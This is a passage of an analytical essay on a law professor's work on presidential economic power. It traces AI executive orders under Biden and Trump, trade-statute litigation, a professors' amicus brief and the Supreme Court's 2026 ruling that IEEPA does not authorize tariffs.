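One of their examples is the AI order that Biden signed on October 30, 2023. He issued it under "the Constitution and the laws", according to the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of especially large AI models, with an initial threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, report on their training, cybersecurity and safety test results. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order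 Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies affected.

The Defense Production Act does not mention AI models. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, argued in January 2025 that Biden had exceeded his authority under it, because earlier presidents had used it for concrete shortages and production problems. Meyer and Sitaraman had made a related point in 2023 about Biden's use of the act for medicines. The act's general language is broad, but its specific examples concern defense production.

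Biden could create the reporting duty simply by signing the order. If the Commerce Department had created it by an ordinary rule, it would first have had to find a statute that gave it the power, then publish a draft with its reasons, take comments from developers and the public, and answer the important objections in the final version. A company could have asked a court to strike down the rule because the department lacked authority or had not explained the rule properly.

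Commerce did follow some of these steps afterward. In January 2024 it was preparing to collect the information through a survey, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). It later proposed a rule on regular reporting and took public comments. By then Biden had decided that developers must report, so the comments could mainly affect how they did it. The procedure was also lighter than usual, because the Defense Production Act normally requires at least 30 days for comments but exempts its regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act. The case therefore mixes presidential regulation with ordinary rulemaking.

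LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, thought a court challenge to the proposed rule was unlikely and expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration dropped them. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, as Frazier, Gavoor and Patja (2025) discuss in *Aram Gavoor on the Trump Administration's AI Pivot*. Commerce had not yet adopted its rule. If it had, the new administration would usually have had to take new comments and give reasons that could survive in court before removing it. The episode supports Meyer and Sitaraman's claim that presidential regulation is unstable.

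Meyer treats AI as a case of presidential power, alongside personal data and energy equipment. He does not seem to have written about AI safety itself, and he does not try to settle how dangerous the models are or which tests developers should run. He criticizes the method, so his criticism would apply equally to an order that made AI safer.

### AI policy under Trump

Meyer and Sitaraman predicted that presidential regulation would become more common. They published before Trump's AI orders of December 2025 and June 2026, so the following comparison is not theirs.

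The December order dealt with state laws on AI. Members of Congress had tried to ban such laws in July 2025, but the proposal failed in the Senate. Trump's order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulations* (2025), an article for corporate lawyers. The order fits the prediction in one respect, because the President used it to pursue a goal that Congress had failed to enact. But it is closer to presidential administration, because it put no new duties on AI companies and relied on government lawyers and agencies to carry out his policy.

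The June 2026 order dealt with security but was voluntary. It created a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws, and it planned a framework for reviewing the most advanced models. Just Security describes this approach as coordinated self-regulation. Lawfare described what was apparently an earlier draft, under which the National Security Agency would have led classified tests to decide which models were covered. That draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. If companies follow the voluntary framework, it will work much like the soft law Meyer studied early in his career, though it won't be presidential regulation in the strict sense.

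An event between the two orders fits the prediction better. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the AI developer Anthropic if it did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whose account is quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump had rescinded Biden's AI order a year earlier, but his administration was now ready to use the same statute against an AI company. Such a threat is not a regulation, but it can change a company's behavior without giving a court anything to review. So presidents have continued to make AI policy without Congress, but unlike Biden's order, the two later orders did not impose binding rules on developers.

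## The work with Kathleen Claussen and the Supreme Court tariff case

Meyer's articles with Sitaraman deal with the President's economic powers in general. With Kathleen Claussen, who had criticized his article on worker aid and now teaches at Georgetown, he returned to trade and examined how government lawyers defend those powers in court. *Economic Security and the Separation of Powers* (2024) describes an argument that both the Trump and Biden administrations had used. According to this argument, Congress has delegated part of its foreign commerce power to the President, who also has his own constitutional powers over diplomacy and defense. If trade is a matter of security, the two overlap, so courts should read trade statutes generously or excuse the President from their limits.

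### How security arguments stretched trade statutes

Meyer had faced this argument as a litigator. In *American Institute for International Steel v. United States*, he represented plaintiffs who challenged Trump's 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminum. They argued that Section 232 was unconstitutional because it set no limit on the tariffs a President could choose. The Justice Department had a good answer in a 1976 Supreme Court decision that upheld import fees under the same statute, but it also argued that Congress had merely added its own authority to the President's "independent powers".

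Claussen and Meyer accept that reasoning for war, because the Constitution divides military authority between Congress and the President, but not for tariffs, because the President has no tariff power of his own for a statute to strengthen. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most trade cases, ruled against Meyer's clients in 2020 because of the 1976 decision. It added that the President has some independent authority over national security and foreign affairs.

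The Turkish tariffs of 2018 are a clearer example. Section 232 gives the President 90 days to decide what to do after the Commerce Department reports a threat, and 15 more to act. Trump raised the rates for Turkey months after that deadline. Government lawyers argued that he could keep adjusting his tariffs because foreign policy and security are executive matters. Three judges of the Court of International Trade, which tries these cases, unanimously disagreed. The Federal Circuit reversed by two votes to one, so the President won even though four of the six judges who considered the deadline thought it bound him. The majority reasoned that a President who announces a course of action in time may add to it later.

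Biden made a similar claim about trade agreements. In 2023 Congress approved an agreement with Taiwan and required the administration to show it drafts of any later ones. Biden signed the law but indicated that he would disregard such requirements where they infringed on his power to negotiate. He had a better case than the lawyers who defended the tariffs, because even Claussen and Meyer accept that the President may control negotiations.

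It is less clear how far judges believed the argument. The Turkish decision rested mostly on the words of the statute, and the Court of International Trade rejected the government's claim that the tariffs on China were exempt from ordinary administrative law. Claussen and Meyer reply that the logic of a constitutional claim can influence judges even if they don't endorse the claim. That is plausible but hard to prove from a few opinions, especially since one judge, Richard Taranto, wrote four of the main ones.

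### Three proposals for Congress

Claussen and Meyer propose, first, that tariffs and other trade restrictions imposed for economic security should lapse after 90 or 180 days unless Congress votes to keep them. The rule would cover IEEPA, Section 232 and the part of Section 301 that lets the government choose whether to act. As under Corker's bill, a tariff would need a majority in both houses to stay in force, whereas now 34 of the 100 senators can keep one in place by sustaining the President's veto.

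Under the proposal, the President could still act quickly in a crisis. But a tariff can do a lot of damage in 180 days. A President whose authority ran out under one statute could also turn to another, so the proposal would have to cover all the main statutes at once.

The second proposal would bar the executive branch from relying on an international agreement to change how goods or services are imported, exported or regulated unless Congress had authorized the agreement beforehand or approved it afterward. Presidents could still negotiate and could sign the kind of nonbinding accord that Meyer studied with Guzman, but they would need authority from another statute to carry out such an accord at home.

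Third, Claussen and Meyer would end the Federal Circuit's exclusive jurisdiction over most trade appeals. The court is mainly a patent court, and one of its judges estimated in 2018 that patents took up more than 80 percent of its time. Other appeals courts rarely hear trade cases, so there are few of the conflicting rulings that often lead the Supreme Court to take a case. Claussen and Meyer would send the appeals to the D.C. Circuit, which specializes in disputes with federal agencies, or directly to the Supreme Court.

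Later events weakened the argument for this third change. In 2025 the full Federal Circuit ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs, with Taranto writing for the four dissenters, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on a fast schedule. The government may have won its earlier cases more because of which judges sat on the panels than because of the court's specialty.

All three reforms would need the President's signature or enough votes in Congress to override a veto. Claussen and Meyer suggest putting them in a larger trade bill that also gives the President something he wants.

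### The tariffs of 2025 and the professors' brief

In 2025 Trump became the first President to impose tariffs under IEEPA. He declared an emergency over illegal drugs and put duties of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. He declared a second emergency over trade deficits and charged at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of them. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued in two cases, which led to the Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

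On October 24, 2025, Meyer filed an amicus brief on the challengers' side as counsel of record for eight law professors, including himself. In *Brief of Professors Julian Arato, Rachel Brewster, Harlan Grant Cohen*, Arato, Brewster and colleagues (2025) argue that the power to tax imports belongs only to Congress, so courts should read a statute that delegates it like any other economic statute. They also argue that Congress has delegated this power many times, but always explicitly and with limits. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, and if it allowed them it would set no maximum rate, no time limit and no requirement to investigate first.

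Much of the history in the brief comes from Meyer's research with Claussen, and it begins in Britain. In 1713 Britain and France ended a long war with a treaty of peace and a treaty of commerce. The Crown could make peace by itself, but it needed legislation to change tariffs, even to settle a war. The commerce treaty would have removed extra duties on French goods, and the House of Commons voted down the legislation.

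The framers of the Constitution knew this system. They debated whether Congress or the states should control foreign trade, and whether trade laws should require a two-thirds vote in each house. Nobody seems to have suggested giving the power to the President.

During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorized the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but the Secretary of the Navy told his captains to seize ships sailing to or from them. Captain George Little seized a Danish ship coming from a French port. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held him liable because the law had not authorized the seizure, even though he had followed his orders in good faith.

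President Madison was similarly careful. A law of 1809 let him lift a ban on British trade if Britain stopped violating American neutral commerce. He lifted it in April after receiving British assurances and restored it in August when they proved worthless. In December 1813, during a declared war with Britain, he asked Congress for a new embargo instead of ordering one himself.

This history strongly supports the professors' first claim. *Little* is less useful for the second, because it involved a clear limit that the Navy ignored, whereas the dispute over IEEPA was about what a broad phrase allowed. Madison may also have gone to Congress partly for its political support.

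Early practice was also more mixed than the brief suggests. A 1794 law let President Washington impose an embargo whenever he thought public safety required it. As the professors note, he could use the power only while Congress was out of session, and any embargo ended fifteen days after Congress reconvened. But the decision was his, and it involved more than finding facts. In their 2024 article, Claussen and Meyer had themselves written that laws passed between 1794 and 1890 left the President largely free to decide what the national interest required.

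Section 232 also poses a problem for the claim that Congress is always explicit, because it lets the President "adjust the imports" of a product without listing duties as a way to do so. Arato and colleagues answer that another part of the section mentions duties. The claim that Congress always sets limits is stronger, since even the 1794 law had an end date.

The government's best historical argument was based on the 10 percent surcharge President Nixon put on imports in 1971. An appeals court upheld the surcharge in 1975 under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the President "regulate" importation. Congress used the same language in IEEPA two years later. The professors mention the decision only to point out that Nixon could not exceed the tariff rates Congress had enacted.

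### Wartime duties and the fee on chips

Arato and colleagues respond at length to a different historical argument, made by Aditya Bamzai, a law professor who filed a brief supporting neither side. He argued that Americans had long understood the power to wage war to include a power to charge duties, and that Congress wrote that understanding into the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 and carried it over into IEEPA.

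Two of his examples were duties that American forces collected in occupied ports, in Mexico in 1847 and in the Philippines in 1898. The professors reply that these were not taxes inside the United States. In 1850 the Supreme Court held that American control of the Mexican port of Tampico did not change the duties owed on goods shipped from there to the United States.

Bamzai's third example came from the Civil War. In 1861 Congress banned trade with the rebel states except under a license from the President, and Lincoln's administration charged four cents a pound for licenses to trade in cotton. The Supreme Court upheld the fee in 1874. The professors say the decision shows only that a power to license trade includes a power to charge for the license. They add that a license fee is legally different from a tariff.

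They illustrate the difference with the 15 percent license fee that Trump imposed on exports of certain computer chips to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so if the fee is a tax, not even Congress could authorize it. If it is a true license fee, it is lawful as long as a statute allows it. They do not say which it is. On $100 million of chips, the charge would be $15 million, which looks much more like a tax than a payment for processing an application.

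The distinction could also undermine their own case. IEEPA expressly lets the President regulate through licenses. If he required a license for every shipment of foreign shoes and charged 10 percent of the shipment's value for it, the importer would pay the same amount as under a 10 percent tariff. To close that gap, a court would have to judge a charge by its effect rather than its name, and the brief offers no test for doing so.

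### The ruling

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion. The six justices agreed that a tariff is a tax and that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate securities trading, but everyone accepts that it cannot tax the trades. IEEPA also covers exports, so the government's reading would have let the President tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

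The Court thought the Nixon decision too limited and isolated to have given the phrase a settled meaning. It dealt with Bamzai's examples more briefly than the professors had. All sides agreed that the President has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, so wartime cases had little bearing on these tariffs, and the chain of inferences from them to IEEPA was too weak.

The government's concession on peacetime power was itself a victory for Meyer's side, given what government lawyers had argued in the steel cases. Roberts also wrote that Congress delegates tariff powers explicitly and with strict limits, which closely matches the professors' second claim. His opinion cites Bamzai's brief but not Meyer's brief or articles. The resemblance does not prove influence, since any trade lawyer would have pointed to the same statutes.

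The majority split over the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it as well as on the text. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined. He argued that tariffs are a familiar way to regulate imports, and that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. He also found it odd that a President who may ban a product entirely could not take the milder step of taxing it. Roberts answered that tariffs differ in kind from IEEPA's other powers because they raise money from American importers. This is a sound answer about who may tax, but it leads to the strange result that in an emergency the President may be able to stop all imports of a country's steel, yet cannot impose a 1 percent tariff on them.

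The Court did not define everything that "regulate" allows or decide whether the President could impose tariffs in wartime on his own authority. The war with Iran in 2026 has made the second question a practical one. The professors' evidence from Madison's presidency suggests that the President cannot impose such tariffs without Congress.

### Whether the brief fits the 2023 article

In 2023, Meyer and Sitaraman warned judges against striking down economic measures that presidents take in the name of security. Two years later, Meyer asked the Supreme Court to strike down the largest such measure in decades. A closer reading resolves most of the apparent conflict between the two positions.

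The 2023 article objected to the major questions doctrine but not to ordinary statutory interpretation, and the brief never invokes the doctrine. In the brief, Arato and colleagues argue that tariffs under IEEPA would make the limits in every other tariff statute pointless, because no President would conduct an investigation or accept a deadline if he could avoid both by declaring an emergency. Meyer's position is therefore closest to Kagan's.

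Both texts also argue that courts cannot easily separate foreign from domestic matters. The brief gives the example of income taxes, which dozens of treaties cover. If a statute that never mentions taxes could authorize them whenever a foreign government is involved, presidents could start rewriting the income tax too.

In his concurrence, Gorsuch, for whom Meyer once clerked, complained that Kagan's ordinary interpretation looked much like the doctrine she declined to use, because she too relied on how large and how new the claimed power was. His criticism also applies to the brief, which stresses that no earlier President had used IEEPA for tariffs.

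Gorsuch also drew a different conclusion from Meyer and Sitaraman's idea that the President acts as Congress's agent. He cited old cases in which judges read an agent's powers strictly. In one, from 1841, an English court held that the manager of a mine could not borrow on the owner's credit without express authority, even in an emergency.

The best way to reconcile the two positions is to treat taxes as a special case. Congress can give a President wide discretion over sanctions, which was the main worry in 2023, without also giving him the power to raise money. The ruling leaves asset freezes and import bans in place, so Presidents keep the tools Carter used against Iran. However, this reading does not resolve the practical objections of 2023. Meyer and Sitaraman had warned that courts could weaken a President during a negotiation, and the government told the Court that agreements based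 on the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion. Meyer has to accept that loss, whatever the true figure, to keep taxation with Congress.

### The tariffs that followed

After the ruling, Trump used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 to put a 10 percent tariff on nearly all products from all countries. The section allows a surcharge of up to 15 percent for 150 days to deal with "fundamental international payments problems". Unless Congress extended it, a tariff imposed in February could last only until July. Two lawsuits soon challenged it. One difficulty for the government is that a trade deficit is not necessarily a payments problem, since a country can import more than it exports for years if foreigners keep investing in it.

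The administration also opened investigations under Section 301, which it said could let it restore many of the lost tariffs. Both steps were foreseeable, since Kavanaugh had predicted that the President could impose most if not all of the same tariffs under other laws, and the professors had told the Court that he would still have ample powers over trade.

Meyer has since argued that the ruling should guide the Section 122 cases. In his view, judges should hold the government to its concession and read the statute as they would a domestic economic law, without giving the government extra deference because trade involves other countries. Section 122, unlike IEEPA, expressly authorizes duties, so courts would still have to decide whether the President had met its conditions.

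Section 122 already works much as Claussen and Meyer wanted the other statutes to work, since the tariff ends unless Congress extends it. But a President who completes an investigation under Section 301 before the Section 122 tariff expires can keep similar tariffs in place without a vote in Congress. Section 301 requires a review of those tariffs after four years.
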